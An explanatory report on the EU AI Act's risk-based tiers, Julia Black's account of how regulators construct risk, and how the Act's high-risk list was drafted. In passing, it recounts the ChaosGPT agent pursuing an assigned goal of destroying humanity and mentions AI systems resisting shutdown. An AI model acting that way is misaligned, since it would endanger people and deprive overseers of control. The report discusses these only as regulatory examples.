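# Risk, harm and the EU AI Act: does sorting AI systems by intended use miss diffuse harms?

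## How the EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers the companies and public bodies that develop, sell or use AI systems in the EU, including foreign companies whose systems or outputs reach people there. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules, while other regulators had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. Under Article 1, the law is meant both to promote the uptake of AI across a single European market and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights against the harm AI can do.

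The Act is risk-based regulation, meaning that duties grow with the assessed level of risk. Article 3 defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity; the current wording appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The legislators listed practices and uses in advance, and a company finds its system's tier mainly by comparing the system's intended use with those lists. No authority calculates the risk of each new system before assigning it a tier.

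Article 3 defines three terms that recur throughout the law. Suppose a software firm sells a program that sorts job applications, and a supermarket chain buys it. The software firm is the provider because it developed the system and put it on the market under its own name. The supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. Someone who uses an AI system outside any professional activity is not a deployer. The program's intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in the instructions, marketing and technical documents.

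### The four tiers

The Act is usually pictured as a pyramid. *AI Act*, a public guide from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives the pyramid four levels: unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. The law itself has separate chapters on banned practices, high-risk systems and transparency, and the bottom level is whatever those chapters don't cover. The levels can overlap, since a high-risk system may also have transparency duties.

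At the top are the banned practices of Article 5. An everyday example is software that infers the emotions of call-centre staff from their voices while they work. Nobody may sell it for that purpose or use it in a workplace or school, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5 also bans:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm
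- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, under the same condition
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages
- predicting crimes from a person's profile or personality alone
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of images
- inferring traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data
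- live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as the search for missing persons

Two new bans cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Article 5 therefore has ten entries, although the Commission's guide counts nine because it treats the two new ones as one. Violating Article 5 carries the heaviest fines in the Act. According to the newsletter writer Luiza Jarovsky in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), fines for violating the new bans run up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

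High-risk systems are legal, but most of the Act's duties apply to them. The provider of a high-risk system, such as a program that sorts job applications, must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. This means identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reducing them to an acceptable level. The training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must examine them for bias. The provider must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, supply clear instructions, make the system appropriately accurate and secure, and design it so that a person can oversee, override and stop it.

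Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. The provider carries out this assessment itself for the job-application program and for nearly everything else on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 43 involves an outside body only for biometric systems, and the provider may do without one if it has fully applied the official technical standards. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking also found on toys and kettles, and registers the system in an EU database.

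The supermarket chain, as the deployer, also has duties, which Osborne Clarke sets out. A deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and keep the logs for at least six months. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

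The third tier consists of the transparency duties in Article 50. The provider of a customer-service chatbot, for example, must design it so that people learn they are dealing with a machine. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. According to Jarovsky, the maximum fine for failing to do so is 15 million euros or 3% of turnover. The Commission has published guidelines to help companies comply, and the law firm Cobalt mentions a voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content. None of this requires a company to assess how its chatbot or image generator affects its users.

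All other AI systems, such as spam filters, are in the bottom tier. The Act imposes almost nothing on these systems, although data protection and consumer law still apply. According to the Commission's guide, most AI systems pose limited to no risk. Article 4 requires every provider and deployer, whatever the tier, to support "AI literacy", roughly the knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. Until 2026 they had to ensure a sufficient level of it, as far as they could. Now they only have to take measures to support its development and don't have to ensure any particular level.

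The EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, in a separate chapter. The duties for these models depend on what they can do, while the duties for AI systems depend on risk, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The first route is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (Abut, 2026) sets out these areas for companies trying to classify their own products.

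| Area in Annex III | Example of a listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance by their faces |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the management of road traffic |
| Education and vocational training | Scoring exams |
| Employment | Sorting job applications |
| Essential private and public services | Credit scoring; deciding who receives public benefits |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
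| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping to examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge to research and interpret the law |

To be high-risk, a system used in one of these areas must match one of the particular uses listed under it. For biometrics, the European Commission's *Biometrics* page describes three such uses: remote identification, sorting people into categories, and recognising emotions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, an online copy of the list, adds that these count only insofar as other law permits them. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page explains that decisions on public benefits are included because granting, reducing or reclaiming a benefit can significantly affect a person's livelihood and fundamental rights. Most of the examples in the table likewise involve harm to a particular person from a particular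 decision.

A system on the list can still avoid being classed as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. A program that only files applications by job title might qualify. The provider makes this judgement itself, documents it before putting the system on the market, and registers the system. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal characteristics by automated means. A program that ranks candidates will normally do that.

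The second route to the high-risk tier is through regulated products. Annex I of the AI Act lists existing EU safety laws for goods such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product on health or safety grounds. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The tier therefore depends on the older product law, and the provider follows that law's assessment procedure with the AI Act's requirements added.

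A 2026 amendment narrowed this route somewhat. AI that only makes a product more convenient, more efficient or easier to use no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where few of the Act's articles apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

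### What applies in December 2026

The European Union made those changes in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Its most important effect was to change when the Act's provisions apply. The dates in the table are from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and agree with the amended Article 113.

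| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; the marking duty for generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
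| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the products covered by Annex I |

As of December 2026, the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models all apply. The new bans were the latest to start, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced on 2 December. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Those for Annex III were originally due to begin in August 2026 but were delayed by sixteen months, and those for products were due in August 2027 but were delayed by twelve.

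The European Union said it postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that are supposed to supervise the rules. If a provider follows the standards, its system is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, these bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still under development that month.

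Many systems will be exempt for longer than the table suggests. A high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, as long as one was on the market in time. The provider of the job-application program could therefore sell its first copy in November 2027 and keep selling the unchanged program for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but the amended text sets no final deadline for those meant for private employers or banks.

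Nobody has yet had to comply with the high-risk tier, and no authority has enforced it, so there is no record of harms that it prevented or let through. For now, a claim that the tier misses something is about its design, that is, what is on the lists, what the provider has to look for, and whose risk the provider has to assess. The bans and the transparency duties do apply, but most of them have been enforceable only since August 2026, which is too short a time to show much.

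Julia Black, a scholar of regulation, argues that regulators construct the risks they regulate by choosing which causes and effects to group together, and that this choice shapes what they later see and manage. The AI Act groups risks mostly by a system's intended use. Does sorting AI systems this way miss harms that are spread thinly over many people, add up over many uses, appear late, or come from models with no single purpose?

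## What Julia Black means by risk, and how it differs from harm

Julia Black wrote most of her work on regulation at the London School of Economics, much of it with her colleague Robert Baldwin. They studied how regulators of banks, food and the environment decide what deserves their attention. They start from a conventional definition, close to the one in the AI Act, in which the level of a risk is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. *Risk governance and risk-based regulation* (van der Heijden, 2019) collects ten definitions of risk from the academic literature. The earliest dates from 1756, when the mathematician Abraham de Moivre similarly multiplied the money staked on a bet by the probability of losing it.

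Black accepts that risk is probability multiplied by impact. She focuses on what a regulator has to decide before it can multiply the two, and on how often it lacks one of the numbers.

### One polluted stream in five terms

In *When risk-based regulation aims low*, Black and Baldwin (2012) mention farmers who each let a little effluent run into a river, for example when cleaning their milking parlours. One such farm might be on the bank of a trout stream.

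The effluent in the farm's tank is a hazard, which Black and Baldwin define as the "inherent potential for harm arising from a substance, structure or activity". Effluent can kill fish, and it keeps that potential even if the tank never leaks or the nearest fish is a hundred kilometres away.

A risk is what the hazard may do to a particular target, together with the probability that it will. The target here is the trout. Suppose the tank has a 1% chance of leaking into the stream each year, and a leak would kill 50,000 euros' worth of fish. The expected loss is 0.01 × 50,000, or 500 euros a year. Moving the tank away from the water would reduce the risk without changing the hazard.

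Black and Baldwin use "harm" in its everyday sense, to mean the damage itself, such as fish killed by a leak. That harm is the same whether or not anyone had estimated the chance of a leak.

Black and Baldwin take the term uncertainty from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated it from risk. People face a risk when they know the probabilities and uncertainty when they don't. If the farmer switches to a new cleaning chemical that nobody has studied in rivers, an inspector can't give a probability of harm, such as 0.01, to multiply by the size of the harm. The chemical may still turn out to be worse than the effluent.

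Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation*, describe risks as adverse events that may occur in the future, and problems as things that have happened, are happening or may happen and that require attention. They are responding to Malcolm Sparrow, who wants regulators to organise their work around problems. If a leaking tank killed half the trout last summer and the anglers are complaining, the environmental agency has a problem, and it also has a risk if the tank could leak again.

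Regulators often confuse risk with harm. The Irish Environmental Protection Agency lists odour among its risks because it receives so many complaints about it, though a smell that people are complaining about is already a harm. An agency that responds mainly to harms that are already happening can overlook a serious risk. According to Baldwin and Black, inquiries into mining and chemical disasters found that safety inspectors tended to concentrate on slips and trips, which are frequent, and gave less attention to explosions, which are rare but can kill many people at once.

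Most regulators sort risks into four or five levels rather than working with a figure like 500 euros. Black and Baldwin wrote in 2012 that "low risk" on such a scale means "low priority". Staff use the label to decide how much effort to put in, and another agency may label the same activity differently. Environmental regulators in Britain and Ireland agreed that septic tanks and dry cleaners were low risks, but disagreed about peat harvesting and coal-fired power stations. Black and Baldwin conclude that what counts as a low or a high risk is "a matter of construction".

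These ratings guide an agency's inspectors, whereas the AI Act's tiers determine a company's legal duties. But like the ratings, the Act's "minimal risk" label reflects a decision about priorities rather than a measurement.

### What people can dispute about a risk

Black set out the main objections to the conventional idea of risk in *The role of risk in regulatory processes* (2010), a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Regulation*. This report takes the chapter's argument from the page-referenced summary in Fry's *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) and from Black's openly available papers. Fry criticises the AI Act and similar plans in Australia. On Fry's reading, Black considers the conventional idea of risk "culturally contestable" but politically useful. If the government's job is to reduce risks, calling something a risk gives the government a reason to intervene.

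A risk is the possibility of a bad outcome, so one dispute is about which outcomes are bad. Suppose a program that sorts job applications rejects people with gaps in their careers. The employer may see efficient selection, while a mother returning to work sees unfair treatment. They could agree on how often the program does this and still disagree about whether it should be prevented.

Even when everyone agrees that two outcomes are bad, it may be impossible to say which is worse. Fry gives the example of a regulator weighing the loss of biodiversity against poverty. The formula requires a single scale for impact, and these two harms have no obvious common unit. Regulators then tend to rely on their own perceptions. Black points to research showing that people judge a risk differently depending on how close it is, whether they chose it and how much control they have over it. Experts have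 such biases too. The AI Act avoids the comparison by putting very different uses in one tier. Exam scoring and safety components for road traffic are both high-risk, though an exam scoring failure may deprive a student of a university place and a traffic safety failure may kill someone.

Causation is another difficulty. Regulating a risk makes sense only if what the regulator controls affects the outcome, and with a new technology there may not have been time to find out. The same problem arises in established fields. In *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (2010), Black and Baldwin imagine a year without a salmonella outbreak. The reason may be the local authority's inspections, supermarkets' demands, food producers' own efforts or luck.

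Finally, regulators differ in how much they know about the future. Fry reports that Black distinguishes known knowns, which are risks because people can quantify them, from known unknowns, which are uncertainties, and from unknown unknowns. Black and Baldwin describe the same range in practice. Britain's Health and Safety Executive receives so many reports of slips and trips that it can work out where they are likely to occur. Other regulators deal with rare events that provide little data, or with situations where no probability is available. Officials still call both of these "risk", and Black and Baldwin complain that this often hides the uncertainty.

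All of these objections concern how people arrive at a risk rating. They are reasons for a regulator to explain its choices and to distrust neat scores, but Black does not conclude from them that regulators should stop talking about risk.

### Fry's argument that some AI harms are not risks

Fry takes Black's point about uncertainty and builds a stronger claim on it:

1. Calling an outcome a risk implies that someone can estimate its probability and impact, and that people have some control over the future.
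2. Some AI systems may have outcomes that nobody can foresee, with probabilities that nobody can calculate.
3. It is therefore misleading to call these outcomes risks. They are possible harms of unknown kind and unknown probability, or "unknown unknowns".

Fry also thinks the word "risk" does political damage. People tend to take a risk rating as an objective finding, so it lends authority to a decision to regulate one thing and not another.

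The main example is general-purpose models, which Fry also calls frontier models. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a developer used it to run an autonomous agent called ChaosGPT, whose assigned goal was to destroy humanity. The agent looked up nuclear weapons, enlisted other AI systems and posted messages on Twitter. It came nowhere near its goal, and Fry suspects the developer meant it as a demonstration. Fry thinks it shows how little anyone can predict about what people will do with such a model.

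Fry infers the contrast between risk and harm by combining Black's remarks on uncertainty with an idea from Weimer and the sociologist Anthony Giddens, that modern societies speak of risk because they want to control the future. Black herself distinguishes risk from uncertainty, from hazard and from problem, and she kept the word "risk" when she wrote about AI. In *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, Black and Murray (2019) argue that regulation should manage the risks posed by different models and uses of AI, and not only the ethical issues. They complain that the debate had concentrated on risks to individuals and neglected risks to whole systems.

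Black and Murray also say that regulators usually match rules to risks by considering whether the damage falls on individuals or spreads through a system, and whether compensation can make up for it.

| | Compensation can repair the harm | Compensation cannot repair the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm falls on individuals** | Liability afterwards, as with faulty products | Licensing beforehand, as with medicines |
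| **Harm spreads through a system** | Rules beforehand and remedies afterwards, as with payment systems | Strict control of development and use, as with nuclear power |

A legislator can often place a technology in this table without knowing any probabilities. Black and Murray favor regulating a dangerous and poorly understood technology earlier and more strictly, and they describe this as managing risk.

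Fry's argument also depends on the definition of risk. It works for Knight's, under which an outcome without a known probability is not a risk. But van der Heijden's list includes Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn's 2010 definition of risk as uncertainty about how severe the consequences of an activity will be for something people value. Under that definition, the unpredictable effects of a new AI model are clearly a risk. The AI Act's definition is closer to what Fry criticizes because it mentions probability, but it does not require a numerical estimate.

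The label "unknown unknowns" fits Fry's examples badly. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) are concerned with possibilities that nobody imagines, and to which nobody can therefore assign a probability. Fry's examples include AI systems that resist being shut down, manipulation of public opinion, and mass surveillance by authoritarian governments. People have imagined all of these but cannot give them a reliable probability, which makes them known unknowns in the terms that Fry takes from Black. The difference matters in practice because a law can require developers to test for a danger that people have imagined, such as a model resisting shutdown, but not for one that nobody has thought of.

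Fry also blurs hazard and harm. EU countries score food risks in very different ways, even though scientists have established research on food hazards, and Fry thinks this reflects the difference between risk and harm. But salmonella in a carcass is a hazard, and the harm comes when someone eats the meat and falls ill. Similarly, a language model's ability to write convincing fraudulent emails is a hazard, and the harm comes when a fraudster uses it to empty a pensioner's bank account. Researchers can study that ability before anyone loses money, so regulators have something to examine even without statistics about victims.

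The paper also does not discuss the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which are Fry's leading example of incalculable danger. Fry's criticism of the four tiers therefore cannot show how well the Act deals with these models.

### Harms nobody can calculate and harms nobody counted

Fry also argues that many harms from AI are already known and fall mostly on marginalised groups. In Fry's view, legislators left these harms out because risk categories reflect the interests of the people who write them.

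Search results for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately show Black women, an example taken from a 2023 taxonomy of algorithmic harms by Renee Shelby, Henne and colleagues. Fry argues that results like these reinforce the idea that Black women's hair is unprofessional, which can affect the course of their lives. Fry calls this a serious harm and objects to treating it as a "minimal" risk. Another example is speech recognition that works poorly for some accents, so people have to change how they speak to use it.

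Fry compares the image search with AI systems that determine access to education, but mistakenly says that the Act classes these education systems as "unacceptable", which would mean that it bans them. The Act classes them as high-risk, as Fry's earlier summary states. The mistake exaggerates the contrast, but the Act does treat the two cases differently. It places strict duties on the provider of an admissions system, and its list of high-risk uses does not include image search.

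Anyone can run the hairstyle search and count the pictures, the search company can find out how many people make the search, and researchers can repeat the count every month, so this is hardly an unknown unknown. The effect of the pictures is much harder to establish. If an employer turns down a Black woman with braids, nobody can easily tell whether search results influenced the decision, the employer's existing prejudice did, or both. This is the difficulty about causation that Julia Black describes. But the harm itself is familiar, and the biased output is easier to measure than many of the dangers that regulators deal with every day.

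Fry's two complaints therefore need different remedies. If legislators overlooked a known harm, they can add the use to the list, give more weight to that kind of damage, and consult the people who suffer it. Fry's recommendation to include marginalised groups in the discussion would help here. More research would help too, because a past harm that is likely to happen again is a risk in the most conventional sense, and its recurrence provides data for estimating its probability.

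None of this would do much about a danger that nobody can foresee. Adding hairstyle searches to Annex III, for example, would not prepare a regulator for an unexpected ability in the next language model. Preparing for that takes caution before release, monitoring afterwards and the power to change the rules quickly. But those measures would not help Black women if legislators already knew about the biased search results and decided that they didn't matter enough.

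The complaints are also hard to reconcile. It is hard to blame legislators for ranking a harm too low if nobody could have calculated it, and if they could have counted it, they could have done so under a law framed around "risk". Fry's objection to the label "minimal" amounts to a demand for a different ranking, which a risk-based law can meet by moving the use to another tier.

### Acting without exact probabilities

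Even if Fry is right that nobody can calculate the probability of some AI harms, risk-based regulation can still deal with them, because regulators have never needed precise figures before acting. Environmental agencies often use numerical risk assessments, but Black and Baldwin point out in their 2010 paper that food safety and financial regulators in the UK relied mainly on qualitative ones, in which an official judges a firm by its business, managers and record. Even regulators that use the formula "probability times impact" often follow it only loosely.

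Law can also decide in advance who bears the consequences of not knowing how harmful something is. Haines, in *Regulation and risk*, describes the precautionary principle, which has considerable influence in the EU. If the long-term effects of a chemical are uncertain, the presumption is that it should stay off the market until someone shows it is safe. American drug regulation leans towards letting products onto the market after a preliminary approval, with warnings, and correcting them as harmful effects appear. Under both approaches, regulators act without knowing the probability of harm, but the approaches differ in who is exposed until there is better evidence.

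Haines also cites Pat O'Malley's argument that the language of risk helps governments to act when the future is essentially unknowable. Fry thinks people who use the word pretend to know what nobody knows, but O'Malley sees that pretence as part of what makes action possible. Both can be right, since a government that acts on a guess may do some good and still mislead people about how much it knew.

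Applied to the AI Act's tiers, this reply answers one of Fry's complaints better than the other. Fry finds it unclear how the Act calculates the probability of the harms behind its categories. But the tiers rest on lists of uses, so legislators can place a use in a high tier without exact probabilities. Fry's other complaint applies much more strongly to the lists, because a use that legislators left off them is not subject to the corresponding duties, however well researchers have documented the harm.

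Calculation becomes more important once a system is in the high-risk tier. As Fry notes, the provider must estimate how likely the risks are, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. The provider of a program that sorts job applications can compare past rejection rates for men and women. It has much less evidence about what happens when most large employers use similar programs. It can still record that risk as "low", and a reader may not be able to tell this guess from a well-founded estimate. Black and Baldwin warn that a score can seem certain even when the person who assigned it had doubts.

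Black and Baldwin describe several ways that regulators in other fields catch such mistakes. Some regulators check their assessments a year later against what actually happened. They found that supervisors routinely overestimated the quality of firms' management and controls by about 30%. A British government review in 2005 recommended making a small share of inspections random to check the ratings. During the financial crisis, Canada's banking regulator set up a committee on emerging risks so that supervisors could report dangers that the existing categories didn't cover.

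These checks keep the word "risk" and make poor estimates behind it easier to notice. They also depend on someone outside the assessed firm looking at the result. For most uses in Annex III, the AI Act leaves the assessment before sale to the provider, who has a commercial interest in a favourable answer.

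## How regulators construct risks, and how the Act's list of high-risk uses was made

Before a provider can judge how risky its job-application program is, someone has to decide that such programs need judging and which of their effects to consider. Baldwin and Black's 2016 article is mostly about that earlier decision. They describe a risk as a "cluster of different causes and effects" that a regulator assembles for some purpose. The causes and effects are real, but the regulator chooses which of them to group as one risk.

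One of their examples is a chemical that many farmers use in sheep dip, the bath that rids sheep of parasites. The chemical can kill invertebrates in rivers and get into drinking water. An environmental regulator will see a risk to the environment, a health and safety regulator will see a risk to people, and they may disagree about how urgent the problem is. Even within one agency, head office may want to know whether each farm complies with its permit, while the inspectors worry about the river because local politicians do. They may all have their facts right. But an agency that records only permit compliance could find that every farm complies and still not know the river's condition.

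Legislators face the same choice with hiring software. They could define the risk around one program, its provider and the applicants it wrongly rejects, or around all the programs that large employers in a country use and the people whom most of those programs reject. The AI Act takes the first approach. Baldwin and Black consider this kind of choice at least as important as the scoring that follows it, because a risk that nobody recognises never reaches the agenda.

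Baldwin and Black sort the influences on these choices into three groups, which they call drivers: the regulator's ways of thinking, its operational limits, and political and reputational pressure. They draw on earlier research and about a decade of interviews, mostly with British regulators. All three drivers are visible in the making of Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

### From the White Paper to Annex III

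The European Commission published a first version of its approach in a February 2020 White Paper, a discussion document that precedes legislation. This version had only two levels, high risk and everything else. An application was normally high-risk if it was used in a risky sector, such as healthcare, and the use itself was also risky. Software for booking hospital appointments would usually meet only the first condition. A few purposes, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification, counted as high-risk in any sector.

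The European Parliament adopted its own list of high-risk sectors and uses in October 2020. In April 2021, the Commission proposed the AI Act, with four levels of risk and a list of uses in eight areas. Three years of negotiation changed the uses listed under those areas, but not the areas themselves.

The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its position in December 2022. It removed several uses by police and border authorities from the high-risk list, including crime analytics and checking whether travel documents are genuine. It added life and health insurance and critical digital infrastructure. In June 2023, Parliament added systems meant to influence voters. It also added the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms, which select the posts people see.

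The final list includes insurance, digital infrastructure and influencing voters, but not recommender systems. Of all the proposed entries, the one on recommender systems came closest to describing a source of diffuse harm, because the platforms it covered each have at least 45 million users in the EU and any single recommendation usually matters little.

In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, the legal scholars Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023) describe what Parliament asked for in 2020 and the concerns people raised in the Commission's public consultation that year. Comparing both with the final law shows the range of options legislators had.

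| Use of AI | On Parliament's 2020 list | Named by respondents in 2020 | In the final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Yes | Yes | High-risk |
| Grading students | Yes | No | High-risk |
| Remote biometric identification | No | Yes | High-risk; live police use mostly banned |
| Energy supply | Yes | Yes | High-risk if the AI is a safety component |
| Political campaigns or disinformation | Yes | Yes | High-risk if meant to influence how people vote |
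| Automated driving | Yes | Yes | Mostly left to vehicle safety law |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | Outside the Act |
| Financial trading | Yes | No | Not on the list |
| Waste management and emissions control | Yes | No | Not on the list |

Recruitment's inclusion is easy to explain because everyone named it. The evidence the Commission collected only partly explains the other rows.

### The Commission's evidence

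The Commission said it had based its proposal on two years of analysing evidence and consulting interested parties. According to Grozdanovski and De Cooman, the annexes to its 2021 impact assessment name the sources it used to identify high-risk systems, including an external study of known risks to safety and fundamental rights, two public consultations, five closed expert workshops and a literature review. The Commission also used Parliament's list and a catalogue of 132 uses of AI from an international standards report.

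Grozdanovski and De Cooman had no access to the external study or the workshops, so they examined the larger of the two consultations. It ran from February to June 2020 and drew 1,216 responses from 49 countries, though five countries accounted for 58% of them. Its main results on regulation were:

| Question | Responses |
|---|---|
| Does AI need new legislation? | 38% said yes, 29% said existing law might have gaps, 3% said existing law was enough |
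| Should new compulsory requirements apply only to high-risk systems? | 38% said yes, 27% said no, 18% had another opinion |
| Do you agree with the White Paper's definition of high risk? | 22% said yes, 5% said no, 63% did not answer |

Grozdanovski and De Cooman object most to the Commission asking people whether they endorsed a definition of high risk it had already written, rather than what they understood by the term. Grozdanovski and De Cooman had the impression that the Commission had settled its approach and wanted confirmation. In their written comments, respondents also preferred separate rules for each sector, while the Commission proposed one law for all sectors. The two scholars conclude that the Commission disregarded the evidence on several important points.

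This criticism is only partly convincing. A preference for sectoral laws is an opinion about legislation and has no bearing on whether exam scoring is more dangerous than, say, financial trading. The respondents also chose to take part, so their answers don't represent the public, and the 63% who were silent can't be counted as supporters or opponents. Many respondents found the division into high risk and everything else too crude, and the Commission did address this by proposing four levels instead. Grozdanovski and De Cooman could not read the external study, so they cannot show that the Commission had no better evidence.

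A consultation would have been a weak basis for the list even if the Commission had followed it closely, because it records what people fear, and people mostly fear what they have heard about. The Commission conceded in the impact assessment that robust and representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce, because there was too little data and no system for monitoring such harm. The drafters therefore had to rely heavily on judgement, which is where Baldwin and Black expect the drivers to have the most influence.

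### AI as a product with a purpose

Professional training can determine which risks people notice. Baldwin and Black cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of NASA's space shuttle programme, where staff chose which risks to focus on using the scientific methods they had learned in engineering school. These methods also shaped how people throughout the agency understood and reported risk. Before 2008, economists believed that a bank supervisor only had to check whether each bank was stable, so supervisors overlooked the danger in the connections between banks.

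The drafters of the AI Act thought in terms of product safety. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) traces the Act's structure to the EU's general framework for product regulation, which is meant for goods with a specific purpose. A toy manufacturer, for example, states what the toy is for, checks it against the safety requirements and attaches the CE marking. General-purpose models did not fit this framework, so the legislators had to add provisions for them during the negotiations.

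A product safety lawyer looks for a defective product, a manufacturer who can fix it and a person it may injure. If small parts come off a toy car, a child may choke, and the manufacturer can redesign the car. An exam scoring program that marks down dyslexic students fits this pattern well. The provider can find the error by testing the program on those students' essays and correct it before selling it. The pattern fits less well if every school uses a similar program and teachers gradually stop setting the kinds of essay that the programs score badly. No single program is defective, and no provider could prevent the change alone.

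The drafters also thought in terms of fundamental rights. Grozdanovski and De Cooman point out that risks in EU environmental and health law are usually measurable threats of physical harm. The proposed AI Act dealt largely with violations of rights, which are difficult to quantify. A toxicologist can establish the concentration at which a chemical kills trout, but there is no equivalent threshold for unfair treatment by an employer. This difficulty helps explain why the Commission relied so little on measurement when it chose the areas. It does not fully excuse the Commission, since researchers can count how often a program rejects equally qualified men and women.

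### What the regulator has the power to do

Legal powers are the most important of the operational limits that Baldwin and Black describe. Environmental law in England and Wales has four separate regimes, or "silos", for pollution, waste, water quality and radioactive substances. Each has its own tiers, so that some activities need a special licence, some a standard one and others only a notification. When the Environment Agency introduced risk-based regulation, it at first applied it only to activities that needed an integrated pollution permit. The type of permit a site needed determined whether it entered the system, rather than a scientific comparison of its risk with that of other sites.

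Regulators can overlook serious dangers when they lack the mandate, rules or time to deal with them. In December 2005, vapour from a petrol tank exploded at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. The investigators found that nobody involved in planning or regulating the depot had considered what an explosion would do to people living nearby, because this was not in anyone's mandate. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, officials at the US Minerals Management Service knew that new offshore drilling technologies posed serious environmental risks. But they had no rules to enforce against these technologies, so in practice the agency did not treat the dangers as risks. Limited time has a similar effect. The safety inspectors who concentrated on slips and trips were dealing with what they met every day, while explosions remained a distant possibility.

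The EU has no general power to harmonise national laws on human rights, but Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it remove barriers to trade within its single market. The AI Act is based mainly on this article, which the EU also named as the legal basis for the 2026 amendment. A law on this basis can protect rights most easily by setting conditions for selling a product, which reinforced the drafters' habit of thinking of AI as a product.

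Existing legal boundaries also explain why some of the uses people feared are not on the list. Respondents named autonomous weapons, but the Act excludes military systems because national security is the responsibility of the member states. They also named autonomous vehicles, but the Act mostly leaves cars to existing EU vehicle safety legislation. These divisions are silos like those in environmental law, and they can be sensible, because having two authorities approve the same braking system under different rules would make few people safer.

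Regulating in silos can leave some risks uncovered, as it did for the neighbours of the Buncefield depot. Healthcare as a whole is not one of the eight areas in Annex III, and most medical AI reaches the high-risk tier through the law on medical devices. A chatbot sold to people who feel low, but which is not legally a medical device, will usually not be classed as high-risk by either route, even if some of its users are seriously ill.

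Baldwin and Black also quote the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's observation that officials tend not to take a problem seriously unless they can do something about it. The AI Act's main instrument, an assessment that the provider carries out before sale, suits defects that the provider can find and correct. When an effect emerges only because thousands of employers use similar software, it is hard even to say who should have the duty, which may be one reason the Act's list of high-risk uses has no entry for such effects.

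### Whose losses get attention

Regulators also need support from politicians and the public, so they tend to prioritise whatever they would be blamed for if it went wrong. The Dutch environmental regulator had a separate category for "social impacts", meaning issues that were prominent in politics and the media at the time.

Political pressure can lead regulators to give thinly spread harms lower priority. Baldwin and Black describe how Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which protects consumers of financial services, decides whether it has failed. It counts a total consumer loss of more than £150 million as a regulatory failure, but not one of less than £30 million. For losses in between, it considers who lost the money. A £50 million loss could mean that 500,000 people lost £100 each or that 16,667 people lost £3,000 each, and the authority gives the first case lower priority. This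 is defensible, because losing £3,000 can leave a family unable to pay its rent and losing £100 usually can't. But it is a judgement about which losses matter, and a formula that only multiplied probability by total loss would rank the two cases equally.

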